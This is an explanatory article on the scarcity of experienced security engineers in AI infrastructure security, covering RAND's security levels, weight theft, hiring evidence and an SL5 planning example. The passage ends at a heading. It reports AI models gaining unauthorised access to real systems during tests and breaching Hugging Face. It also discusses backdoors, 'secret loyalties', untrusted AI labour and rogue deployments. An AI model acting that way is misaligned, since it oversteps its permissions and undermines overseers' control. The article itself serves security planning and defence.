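# Experienced security engineers in AI infrastructure security: why they are scarce, what they contribute and how they move into the field

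## AI infrastructure security and the people it needs

AI infrastructure security protects AI models, and the hardware, software and data centres that train and run them, from theft, tampering and unauthorised use. It mainly concerns the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Most of its methods come from ordinary information security, but people in the field have to plan for stronger attackers than most companies ever face, which is a large part of why they value experience so much.

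### Why anyone would steal or alter a model

A trained model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called the model weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model performs well, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes of storage and result from everything the lab spent on data, computing time and research. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) puts the research investment behind model weights in the billions.

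A thief skips all of that. According to RAND, someone who has the weights needs only the model's architecture (its structure before training) and computing power to run the model. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights, and in 2024 the computing power cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

Theft of a model's weights also removes safeguards. Labs train their models to refuse certain requests, and they monitor the traffic through their own servers. The monitoring stops once a model runs on someone else's machines, and a person with the weights can remove much of the trained refusal fairly easily. Dan Lahav, who heads the security company Irregular (then called Pattern Labs), concluded that "you can't be safe if you're not secure" in a joint talk with RAND's Sella Nevo, *The AI Security Landscape* (2025).

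Nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model's weights. RAND knew of one or perhaps two leading models that had already permanently leaked, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. This offers limited reassurance, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by the best-resourced states had never become public.

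A saboteur who can alter a model's training data or weights can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour activated by a particular trigger. Every product built on the model then inherits it. *AI security*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, includes among these dangers "secret loyalties", which would lead a system to work persistently towards an attacker's goals.

### How the work differs from its neighbours

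An ordinary company can deter most criminals by patching its software, requiring a second factor at login and training its staff to spot fraudulent emails, because they will look for an easier target. An AI lab needs these measures too, but they won't make a state that wants a particular model give up. RAND cites testimony in which the director of the FBI implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers. States also know techniques that others don't. In 1985 a researcher published a way to read information from the electromagnetic radiation that digital equipment gives off. According to Nevo, many states had been using it since the Second World War.

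Labs are hard to defend against such opponents. Lahav observed that some of the leading labs are essentially start-ups, and that their product has to be online and open to the whole world. RAND judged in 2024 that standard products and practices could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

The model itself may also be a threat. Labs give AI systems access to internal code and tools, and 80,000 Hours warns that such a system might have broader access than any single employee and act faster than people can intervene. Yet the organization considers the work similar overall to conventional security in its methods and mindset. Gekker and colleagues likewise advise building on existing security practice and inventing new methods only where AI requires them.

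Testing a chatbot for bad answers is a different job from securing the infrastructure it runs on. The tester types prompts into a finished product and looks for responses it should not give. An infrastructure engineer may never type a prompt, and worries about which accounts can read the storage that holds the model's weights, or whether a server is running the software it should be. "AI security" can refer to either job. Gekker and colleagues write that a decade ago the field was mostly about inputs that fool classifiers, such as image-recognition systems. It now also includes protecting weights, containing AI agents and using AI for cyber defence, so an applicant can learn little about a job from seeing the phrase in an advertisement.

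### The five security levels

People in the field usually describe how secure a lab is, or ought to be, on a scale from SL1 to SL5. The scale comes from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The report lists 38 ways to steal model weights and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. It defines each level by the attacker that a system at that level can probably stop.

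| Level | Attacker the system can probably stop | RAND's examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; more experienced ones who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority work |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
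| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in operations that the top states can run more than 100 times a year |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The handful of operations that the strongest states put first |

The levels are cumulative, so a lab at SL4 also meets the requirements of SL1 to SL3. As a rule of thumb for policymakers, Nevo described SL3 as broadly meaning security against everyone except states, and SL5 as what a lab would need against China.

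RAND's scale covers the theft of weights but not sabotage, so a high level does not rule out tampering with a model. The experts agreed closely on what SL1 and SL2 require but much less on the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND itself judged that SL5 was out of reach in 2024 and would probably require help from the national security community. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) builds on the report.

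### The problems and the employers

Protecting weights is only part of the field. Abbey Chaver, a grantmaker at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), looked for security problems that matter for catastrophic risk and that few people work on. The resulting post was on the forum LessWrong by 14 February 2026. It leaves out the testing of models through prompts, the measurement of their hacking skills and the defence of critical infrastructure, all of which Chaver considers important but relatively well resourced. Five problems remain, on which Chaver estimated that about 120 people had done significant work:

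- **Model confidentiality and integrity:** stopping outsiders and insiders from copying a lab's weights and algorithms or tampering with its models.
- **Authorisation against misuse:** making sure that only permitted people can use a powerful model for dangerous purposes, for example through identity checks or limits built into chips.
- **Secure compute verification:** proving to an outside party, such as the other side of a treaty, what the chips in a data centre are really computing.
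- **Protocols for untrusted AI labour:** getting useful work out of AI systems that may be working against their owners, by means of narrow permissions and close monitoring.
- **Rogue deployments:** preventing, detecting and responding to cases in which a model runs without its developer's oversight.

Chaver expects a policy institute to define a problem and propose a solution, a technical organisation to turn the proposal into something usable, and labs to adopt it because someone sells it to them or because a standard or law requires it. Location verification for AI chips has already gone through most of these steps. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, promoted the idea, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan later mentioned it, and the chipmaker Nvidia developed it as a feature.

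Chaver considers policy institutes, of which RAND is the best known, the most mature part of this chain, and several could take on more staff. They want people with strong technical backgrounds who can also write for policymakers. Engineers can work on the problems most directly at frontier labs, though the work there tends to focus on whatever is urgent. Cloud providers matter because labs run models in their data centres, so the providers' own engineers are partly responsible for protecting those models.

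Government employers include the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute. According to 80,000 Hours, they pay less than other employers, while non-profits and small companies can often match ordinary security salaries. Two of the non-profits, Redwood Research and Palisade Research, work on keeping AI systems under control.

Among the start-ups and contractors, Irregular sells security testing and audits to labs and governments, and Amodo Design builds prototypes to a client's specification. Chaver finds this technical layer outside the labs underdeveloped, and many of the policy institutes' proposals have no organisation that would build them. Start-ups may not fill this gap by themselves, because the security that customers will pay for today can fall far short of SL5.

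### The people in short supply

Chaver's list of what the field "seems to be most bottlenecked on" begins with "Midcareer security engineers from frontier lab, hyperscalar, or national security backgrounds". Next are people with deep experience of machine-learning systems, especially infrastructure and hardware, and people who can do policy or industry advocacy, including writing standards. In the post's summary, Chaver instead asks for experience in security engineering and research, "especially" at hyperscalers or in national security, and mentions neither career stage nor frontier labs. Chaver describes the investigation behind the post as relatively shallow and the opinions as personal, not Coefficient Giving's.

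The three backgrounds involve different working weeks. At a frontier lab, an engineer might start with a request from researchers who want the weights of a new model copied to another cluster of machines. The engineer considers whether that copy should exist at all, and whether the experiment could run through an interface that never exposes the weights. Later in the week, the engineer might review code that touches the weights, investigate an alert about an unusual transfer, and argue with a team about how many of its members need access.

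Hyperscalers are the cloud providers with the largest data centre operations, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Their security engineers look after very large fleets of near-identical servers, shared by customers who must never see each other's data. They may roll out a fix to the servers' built-in software without interrupting service, or work on attestation, the cryptographic proof that a machine has the hardware and software it is supposed to have. AI model weights are kept on the same kind of machine, although much of this work is not specific to AI.

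National security work includes at least two trades, offense and defense. People in offense look for unknown flaws in software and plan how to enter foreign networks and stay there unnoticed. In defense, some people run classified networks that are not connected to the internet, and others do counterintelligence, which includes looking for colleagues whom a foreign service has recruited or pressured. Most of these people need a security clearance, a government's decision that a person may see classified information.

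OpenAI and Anthropic are already recruiting from this third group, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. Counterintelligence staff are not necessarily engineers, so these figures cover only part of what Chaver means.

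Chaver does not say how many years of experience make an engineer "midcareer". The term is most useful if it means an engineer who has enough practice to design and lead security work without supervision and who still does technical work. That excludes recent graduates, as well as security chiefs who spend their days on budgets and board meetings. Independence matters because, as 80,000 Hours notes, many AI safety organisations are small and have few staff with hands-on security experience, so a newcomer may get little feedback from colleagues.

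The 80,000 Hours guide is undated but describes events from about June 2026, and its assessment is close to Chaver's. It calls the field "short on people across the board", with the most acute demand in infrastructure security, verification and hardware, and for the rare person who has both deep security experience and a real understanding of modern machine learning. It also finds far more junior than senior people in the field. Chaver names the places an engineer should have worked, while the guide lists subjects to know. It also gives a reason to prefer security people to AI specialists, which is that most people will find it much easier to pick up the necessary AI knowledge than to build sufficient security skills.

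## How to tell whether experienced security engineers are scarce

Economists usually say that an occupation has a shortage when employers cannot fill their posts at the pay they offer. People who worry about stolen models often use the word to mean that the world needs more security engineers than anyone is trying to hire. Chaver argues mostly from need, saying that the problems matter and few people work on them, so more people should. That argument could hold even if every employer in the field were fully staffed.

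When employers have vacancies, they benefit from more engineers training for the field or moving into it. If the jobs don't exist yet, those engineers will have nowhere to work until money, regulation or new organisations create them. To tell these situations apart, it helps to look at how many people do the work, how long posts stay open, how pay changes, and what security work employers leave undone.

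### How many people do the work

Chaver arrived at about 120 people by listing the organisations working on each problem and estimating how many people at each one contributed to relevant projects. An appendix to the post gives a range for each area of work. Judging by the work described, six of these ranges cover the five shortlisted problems, because Chaver estimated theft and tampering separately.

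| Problem | Examples of the work | Estimated contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights and algorithms | Putting SL5 into practice; regulation that sets high security standards for labs | 30–40 |
| Tampering with models | Filtering training data and tracing its origin; working out how someone might sabotage development | 30–50 |
| Authorisation against misuse | Identity checks and licences for users; safety limits built into chips | 2–10 |
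| Secure compute verification | Checking training and other jobs across a data centre; protecting the checking tools from tampering | 20–30 |
| Protocols for untrusted AI labour | Narrow permissions and identities for AI workers; monitoring them for rogue actions | 5–15 |
| Rogue deployments | Watching a lab's network boundary and computer use; response plans; secure logs | 1–5 |

The low ends of the estimates add up to 88 and the high ends to 150. The midpoint is 119, so Chaver's figure of 120 probably comes from these rows. The estimates for the smallest areas, rogue deployments and authorisation, are very rough, with the high end five times the low end in both. Theft and tampering together account for well over half of the people.

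Most of the 120 also do other work. Chaver estimates their combined effort at 40 to 60 full-time equivalents, so the average contributor spends between a third and half of a working week on these problems. If the same proportion holds for rogue deployments, the world's effort on that problem was between a third of a full-time job and two and a half full-time jobs.

Chaver argues that the field is neglected by comparing it with other AI-related security work. The figures in the same appendix are 150 to 200 people securing critical infrastructure, 120 to 150 securing code written by AI, and 150 to 200 working on watermarks and other ways to establish where digital content came from. Each of these areas has about as many people as the entire shortlist, or more.

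Chaver warned, though, that estimates such as the 120 probably missed independent and non-public research, and a lab's security team does most of its work in private. Jeffrey Ladish (2024) wrote in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that Anthropic's security team had grown from two part-time members in 2022, including Ladish, to a few dozen by February 2024, and that it planned to double soon. If it did, that team alone could have outnumbered the 30 to 40 people worldwide whom Chaver counted as working on theft two years later.

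Chaver therefore can't have been counting everyone who protects a frontier model. The figure makes more sense as an estimate of how many people are inventing new defences against the strongest attackers or against AI systems themselves. It can help a funder choose between research areas, but it is a poor guide for someone recruiting at a lab. It also predates April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and began moving many more people into security.

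It also covers more than experienced engineers, since some of the work in the table is regulation and policy research, and Chaver doesn't say how many of the contributors are in mid-career. The number of people who match the description at the top of Chaver's talent list and already work on these problems must be well below 120, but the published ranges don't show how far below.

A headcount can't show a shortage by itself, because it doesn't measure demand. If a field has only 120 workers because there are only 120 posts, it has no vacancies.

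### What general workforce surveys can add

News articles about the shortage of security staff often rely on large surveys. ISC2, a membership body that certifies security professionals, surveyed nearly 16,000 practitioners and managers for its 2024 workforce study. It estimated that the world had about 5.5 million cybersecurity workers and needed about 4.8 million more. The 4.8 million is the difference between the staff organisations say they need to be properly secure and the staff available. It doesn't count advertised jobs, and managers who say they need more people have not committed to paying for them. The World Economic Forum's annual *Global Cybersecurity Outlook* similarly asks leaders whether their organisations have the people and skills they need.

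These surveys can't measure a niche this small. Chaver's 120 people would make up about one in 46,000 of the security workers ISC2 estimates there are worldwide. If ISC2 had drawn its 16,000 respondents at random, they would probably have included none of these people. In these surveys, a hospital that can't find someone to run its firewall and a lab that can't find someone to design a data centre to resist a foreign intelligence service both count as short of security staff, but hardly any candidate could fill both posts.

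The surveys do matter for recruitment, because if security staff are hard to find everywhere, a lab that wants to hire a cloud provider's engineers has to outbid an employer that will struggle to replace them.

### Open posts

Vacancies are closer to what economists mean by a shortage. 80,000 Hours advises experienced security people to start applying immediately, without further training, because they "might get hired faster than you'd expect". This would fit a field where employers compete for a few qualified people. But 80,000 Hours wants readers to move into the field, and it gives no figures with this advice on how many posts are open or how long they stay open.

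Vacancy figures would need careful reading anyway. A post may stay open for six months because nobody suitable applied, because the employer rejected suitable people, or because the best candidate turned down the pay. Some employers also advertise permanently and hire whenever a good candidate applies.

A dispute about another job in AI safety shows how hard it is to separate these causes. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser (2026) wrote that Coefficient Giving, where Chaver also works, routinely ends hiring rounds with fewer new grantmakers than planned. It had just extended a deadline because too few people had applied. Several readers did not believe that talent was short. One argued that an organisation isn't short of talent if it turns away even one qualified person for lack of "fit", and complained that employers keep inviting applications and then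 say that too many people applied.

Both sides may be right, because they are partly talking about different applicants. Muehlhauser replied that people straight out of university had done well as general grantmakers, but that specialist roles, such as information security expert, more or less require several years of experience. Coefficient Giving can also hire only so many junior people before it needs more experienced managers to supervise them. An employer can therefore reject hundreds of applicants and still have nobody for the post it most wants to fill. This fits 80,000 Hours' observation that the field has far more junior than senior people.

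A funder who hears that an organisation can't hire security engineers could ask how many applicants met the written requirements, how many received offers, how many declined, and how long the search took. If hardly anyone met the requirements, experienced people are probably scarce, at least among those the organisation can reach. If many met them but few got offers, the funder could first check whether the hiring bar is too high. If candidates keep declining offers, the organisation may need to pay more or offer a better job.

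### Pay

The supply of mid-career engineers is nearly fixed in the short run, since nobody can gain eight or ten years of practice in one year. If demand jumps, employers have to compete for the same engineers, and pay for these posts should rise sharply.

80,000 Hours gives no pay figures, but writes that frontier companies "pay a lot" and that the lower-paying government posts are only a small part of the field. Non-profits can often match ordinary security salaries, so someone who secures an insurance company's network could move to an AI safety non-profit without losing income. Chaver, however, is looking for people from frontier labs and hyperscalers, which are among the best-paying employers of engineers. An ordinary security salary would probably be a large pay cut for them. When a non-profit can't attract such a person, a suitable engineer may exist and even be interested, but want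 more pay than the non-profit offers.

Shares widen the difference in pay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were reportedly preparing to go public at valuations of a trillion dollars. Staff who own shares in such a company may gain far more from them than from their salaries, and charities and government agencies have nothing equivalent to offer.

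People also choose employers for reasons other than pay. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company has recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. He has an interest in saying this, and he is describing all staff, not security staff in particular. But if his claim is even partly true, an employer with a convincing mission can hire for less than its competitors pay.

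High pay at labs doesn't prove that security engineers are scarce, because labs pay most of their technical staff well. It is better to compare the pay of security engineers with that of other engineers of the same seniority at the same lab, over several years. Outsiders can do this because several US states, including California, require employers to include a pay range in job advertisements, though the ranges normally leave out shares. If pay for the security posts rises faster than for the others year after year, the lab is probably having trouble filling them. If it doesn't, and the lab still says that it can't find anyone, the lab hasn't yet tried the most obvious remedy, which is to raise security engineers' pay relative to other engineers'.

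### Work that labs left undone

Unfinished security work is good evidence that security engineers are needed, and sometimes it also shows what was missing. The most detailed public example is Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which describes what the company changed before and after several of its models broke into real systems during tests.

In early April 2026 Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. The company had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, staff were using autonomous AI agents on a scale that did not suit the existing access controls, and the company kept adding infrastructure. Anthropic temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy.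 Some researchers moved to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped work on most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

Within weeks, Anthropic alone reassigned as many people as the high end of Chaver's estimate for the whole world. Not all of them were working on security, and they were not doing the kind of research that Chaver counted. Still, the episode supports the view that labs have the people for security work but haven't made it a priority. Anthropic already employed people who could do this work, but they were building products until April. After the reassignment, the company cut the number of accounts with standing access to model weights, blocked outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default, made internal services verify each other's identity and retired old configurations.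 Security engineers have recommended measures like these for many years.

However, the security team directed the effort, which meant deciding which accounts should lose access, how much isolation was enough and when a team could go back to its products. A product engineer can rewrite a service so that it checks who is calling it, but deciding which of several hundred services to start with takes someone who knows how attackers move through a network. Anthropic's account doesn't give the number of people who made these decisions. There were probably far fewer than 150, and the reassigned engineers would have achieved much less without them. A lab can reassign staff to make up for a shortage of engineers, but a shortage of security experience is much harder to make up for.

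The spring effort also overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems while an outside organisation was testing the models. A mistake in the organisation's setup had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic writes that its internal security did not contribute to the incidents. It blames the models' behaviour and a failure of operational security, since it had relied largely on the test environment's configuration when it needed several layers of defence.

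The fixes were ordinary. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, to keep the keys to the model outside it and to monitor the model in real time. With 150 extra engineers, Anthropic had enough people to do this in the spring, but apparently nobody had thought to look at the evaluation environments. A large part of an experienced security engineer's job is noticing boundaries that nobody is watching, so the incidents are some evidence that experience, rather than staff, was scarce. The evidence is not conclusive, because experienced people overlook things too.

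Something similar happened with Anthropic's training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise. By spring 2026 the company was producing them faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments, a person had to judge each case, and problems began to appear faster than the company could fix them. Anthropic froze all changes for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of the environments in use. More reviewers would have shortened the queue, but some reviewers had also dismissed real problems as false alarms, and hiring more people with the same judgement would not have fixed that.

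OpenAI has also created new work for security staff. Nolan reports that it paused some training for two weeks after its models breached the AI company Hugging Face. It then introduced monitoring that alerts its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and pauses the activity automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Someone has to be available to answer these alerts at all hours, and covering a 168-hour week with one person on duty takes more than four full-time employees, before allowing for holidays and illness. These employees need enough experience to decide within half an hour whether to let a costly training run continue.

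Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that companies need to use the extra time to build serious preventative controls, "which still seem to be missing".

### Whether the problem is priorities rather than people

Ladish's 2024 talk contains the best-developed argument that more engineers would not be enough. Ladish, who by then ran the non-profit Palisade Research, guessed that most labs were between SL2 and SL3, and thought that their own reasons for protecting their weights might get them to SL3, and a few of them to SL4, but not to SL5. According to RAND, reaching SL5 might take five years of research. Ladish guessed that it would cost about a third of an AI company's total budget, but stressed that this was not a careful estimate. A company that spent that much would fall behind competitors that didn't, so each has a reason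 to hold back even if all of them would be safer with SL5.

If Ladish is right, a lab will hire only as many engineers as SL3 requires. Its posts will be full and its salaries stable, so neither vacancies nor pay would show that its weights are still exposed to the most capable states. Training another hundred engineers would change little, because no one would have a reason to employ them to work on SL5.

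Some of the evidence supports Ladish. Anthropic's security team grew from two part-time staff to a few dozen in about two years, under a new head with long experience at Google. Ladish also described about 100 people at events around the hacker conference DEF CON, a reading group to train security engineers, and many more people asking how to get involved. Evidently, a well-funded lab could hire a security team if it wanted one. But some of Anthropic's hires must have left other employers, so its success is weak evidence that every lab could have done the same at once.

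One reply to the argument from incentives is that the cost of SL5 depends partly on people. If more engineers knew how to build such systems, and outside organisations had already tested the designs, SL5 would cost less and a company might be willing to pay for it. Chaver adds that lab security teams concentrate on what is urgent, so others need to reduce the risk in solutions that the labs will want later. Ladish's optimism also supports this reply. Ladish thinks the problem requires a great deal of skilled engineering but no new fundamental science, because specialists already know how to secure each part of the system.

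The other reply is that incentives can change much faster than the workforce. If a government made SL5 compulsory next year, or a lab suffered a disastrous theft, demand for these engineers would rise within weeks, but supply would take years to catch up. Someone who expects such a change has a reason to build up the workforce now, even if current vacancies don't justify it.

### Anthropic's training delay

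The priorities explanation became weaker, at least for one company, in November 2026, when Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining (the first and most expensive stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wrote in the announcement that the main purpose was to gain time to improve the security around the model's weights and its alignment (reposted by StanislavKrym, 2026, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

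A company that accepts such a delay doesn't treat security as an afterthought, and it can't be short of money for salaries in any ordinary sense. If a few more engineers could have finished the work six weeks sooner, Anthropic would presumably have paid very high salaries to get them. The delay therefore looks like evidence that the company lacked something money could not buy quickly.

That input may not have been engineers. A newcomer takes weeks or months to learn a lab's systems, so even an unlimited supply of excellent candidates in November might not have shortened the delay at all. Some security work, such as replacing hardware or testing a new design, also takes a certain amount of time however many people do it. Amodei gave both security and alignment as reasons for the delay, without saying how much of it each accounted for.

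Some readers doubted that the delay was a real sacrifice. One asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would now use its computing power for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another reader replied that the company was making other sacrifices too, including moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, and that better security for the weights had been necessary for a long time. Outsiders can't easily check either view. The delay is fairly good evidence that Anthropic now weighs security against speed, but weak evidence about what the company would do with more engineers.

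### Auditors and new demand

Governments and companies are also creating demand for people who can check a lab from outside. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX will hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The companies also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. These are goals of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

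The companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the deadline on 3 December, four weeks before it falls. That is too little time to train experienced auditors, so the first ones will have to be people who already do similar work at audit firms, security companies or organisations that evaluate models. Auditors should also be independent of the company they examine, which makes it awkward to use people who have just left its security team, although they know its systems best. At first, then, the Accord will mostly move experienced people between jobs. It could increase their number later if audit firms expect lasting business and start to train junior staff.

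It is hard to say how much of this demand will fall on infrastructure security. A safety auditor may examine only how a model behaves, not who can read its weights. The companies are also due to hire their auditors before the January dates for control standards, so auditors hired in December may not know exactly what they will have to check. Because the Accord is nonbinding, a company that misses the deadline mainly risks its reputation.

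In the essay, Amodei goes further and proposes legislation that would require risk assessment, testing, auditing and "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a lab with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has already begun working with some. If Congress passed such a law, labs would need outside reviewers permanently. They would also need more security staff of their own, because each evaluator would add an account to protect and a person whom a foreign intelligence service might try to recruit.

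### Other candidates for the bottleneck

The field may have few people because grantmakers are scarce, rather than experienced security engineers. According to Muehlhauser's post about grantmakers, philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance over the next several years, but very few people can find and vet projects for them. Muehlhauser expects a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If the organisation hires one fewer grantmaker, that money usually goes unspent for another year.

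One critic replied that about 1,400 full-time equivalents work on AI safety, by their estimate, and that there are about 50 full-time grantmakers, or one for every 28 workers. The critic thought a grantmaker could surely handle more than that. Another pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires temporary grantmakers who distribute millions of dollars after a month or two of investigation, and named five organisations that could each use another $10 million.

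A Coefficient Giving grantmaker answered that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the relevant comparison was with people who could work on AI safety if funded. Grantmakers spend much of their time creating projects by identifying a gap, finding a founder and helping the new organisation get started. The grantmaker cited Chaver's own work with Heron, an organisation that advises on security careers, on a list of pressing security problems and the programmes that now address them.

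A shortage of grantmakers limits the hiring of security engineers mainly outside the labs. Anthropic can hire without philanthropic grants, but a non-profit that wants to build and test SL5 hardware may well need one before it can advertise a post. If Muehlhauser is right, the field lacks some engineers because nobody has yet approved the grants that would pay them.

A shortage of founders is a related constraint, because engineers can't apply to organisations that nobody has started. The summary of Chaver's post includes "leaders and entrepreneurs" among the main bottlenecks, but the fuller discussion of talent puts entrepreneurs in a list of other useful people. Muehlhauser also calls founders a bottleneck, although grantmakers can partly overcome it by spending more time looking for them. In security, the founder will often have to be an experienced engineer or recruit one immediately,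 because the customers are labs that can tell whether a product is good. More founders would therefore increase the demand for experienced engineers, who are at the top of Chaver's list.

All these claims come from people with an interest in the answer. Muehlhauser was recruiting grantmakers, Chaver funds security work, and 80,000 Hours encourages career changes. They may still be right, since people trying to fill a gap usually know it well. But two colleagues at the same funder have named different shortages as the main one, and strictly speaking a "bottleneck" is the single input that holds everything else back. More plausibly, different employers lack different things. A lab has money and engineers but may lack experienced people to direct them. A non-profit may have a good design but no one who has run a large data centre, and a proposed start-up may have neither a founder nor a grant.

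Standards writers could become scarce sooner than the others. Chaver found that few technical standards were ready for legislators to adopt and that the industry rarely met to agree on them. Without a standard, an auditor has nothing definite to check, and a lab can't tell whether ten more engineers would bring it up to the required level. The work suits security engineers who can write and are patient enough for committee work, so it draws on the same small group of people.

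Engineers who build and run machine-learning infrastructure are the hardest to distinguish from experienced security engineers. Chaver wants technical organisations outside the labs to have strong security skills "across the ML stack", from the chips to the training software. These organisations also need advice from people who know how labs work, because a lab won't adopt a device that slows its training or doesn't fit its servers. Anthropic could reassign 150 engineers who already knew its systems, but a start-up with five employees may do better by pairing one experienced security engineer with one infrastructure engineer than by looking for one person who has mastered both fields.

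## From a security target to a list of jobs

A lab's board may ask its security manager to make sure that a model can "withstand a capable state". To turn this target into a list of jobs, the manager has to work out which measures, or controls, it requires, and then who could build and run them. Until then, the manager can't tell how many of the jobs need an experienced engineer.

Suppose a lab with 3,000 employees is training a new model on a cluster it rents in a cloud provider's data centre. The weights take up 2 terabytes. The lab has not released the model, but 300 researchers work with it every day.

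### The asset and the attacker

Besides model weights, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* aims to protect research and software that would help a rival build a similar model, inputs that an attacker could poison, and outputs from which a rival could reconstruct some of the model's abilities.

The choice matters because a control that protects one asset may do nothing to protect another. A limit on outgoing data makes it hard to steal 2 terabytes of weights but hardly affects the theft of a research idea, which may fit in a few lines of code (Thiergart, 2025, in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights). Thiergart, who is listed first on the SL5 standard, also expects sabotage to matter more as AI takes over AI research. A country that has caught up with a rival has less reason to steal its model, but could still gain a lot by secretly sabotaging its training run.

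In the example, the manager decides to protect the weights first and guard against tampering second, and accepts weaker protection for research ideas. Putting this decision in writing helps the board understand what protection it is not getting.

"A capable state" is also too vague, because it could mean a state's routine operations, which SL4 should stop, or its top-priority ones, which SL5 is meant to stop. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes the SL5 attacker as comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, with years to spend and a budget of up to $1 billion. It also treats an AI model that works against its owners as a kind of insider, but leaves measures specific to that threat for later versions, so a manager worried about the model itself will need more than this standard.

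### Choosing a level and a date

RAND generally advises labs to put one level's controls firmly in place before paying for the next, since the cost rises steeply. But it advises labs that must move up several levels within a few years to start early on the measures that take longest.

Version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* covers only these slow measures. It has 43 controls, written as additions to a catalogue that the US standards agency NIST maintains and many high-security organisations already use. They mostly concern buildings, chips, suppliers, networks and staff vetting. The task force behind the standard wants labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The draft is uneven. It covers AI chips in detail, for instance, but most of its supply-chain controls only refer the reader to existing NIST guidance.

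Much of SL5 is beyond a single lab. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for a collection by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, proposes a national programme that would coordinate government agencies over two to three years. If US security depended on protecting these systems tomorrow, Nevo writes, the country would "still be years away from being able to do so". The programme has five parts:

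- **Software:** auditing and rewriting the code that labs depend on. A leading lab's codebase can run to billions of lines.
- **Hardware:** making the government's protections against tampering available to chip makers, and funding new ones until they work outside the laboratory.
- **Personnel:** background checks for AI staff, which may require changes to employment law. Rules for the nuclear industry offer a precedent.
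- **Facilities:** a feasibility study, then small pilot sites that can run models but not train them, then full-scale data centres.
- **Shared operations:** quarterly attack exercises led by US intelligence and military agencies, and faster clearances so that key industry staff can receive classified warnings.

The data centres would take the most effort. Nevo expects them to cost tens of billions of dollars, and wants the government to own them and run them with private partners, as it does with the Department of Energy's national laboratories. The pilot sites would also train staff and could securely house a model that turned out to be dangerous only after training. Nevo does not estimate how many engineers the programme would need. The programme is meant to give the country the option of SL5, so a lab could wait before adopting the tools, but someone would have to develop them now.

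The imaginary lab could sensibly aim for SL4 on its current cluster and start the slowest SL5 work at the same time. It would then have to hire a few people much earlier than the level itself requires, such as an engineer who can tell chip makers what the lab will need in 2029.

### The main controls

#### Few copies of the weights

From SL3 upwards, RAND recommends that a lab keep its weights in a small number of centrally managed places, where researchers cannot freely make copies. Several people, including a senior executive, should have to approve each new full copy. RAND suggests that at most 20 people should be able to make copies and at most 50 should have direct access to the weights on an isolated network. The experts it interviewed disagreed about these limits. Some insisted that the total number of people with access to the weights be in the low tens, while others thought such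 a reduction was unnecessary or impossible.

SL4 also requires storage that is physically separate from everything else. RAND suspects that a cloud provider's standard service can't offer this, and says that the lab's hardware needs at least its own room. The imaginary lab will therefore have to renegotiate its lease before it changes any settings.

#### Limits on data leaving the cluster

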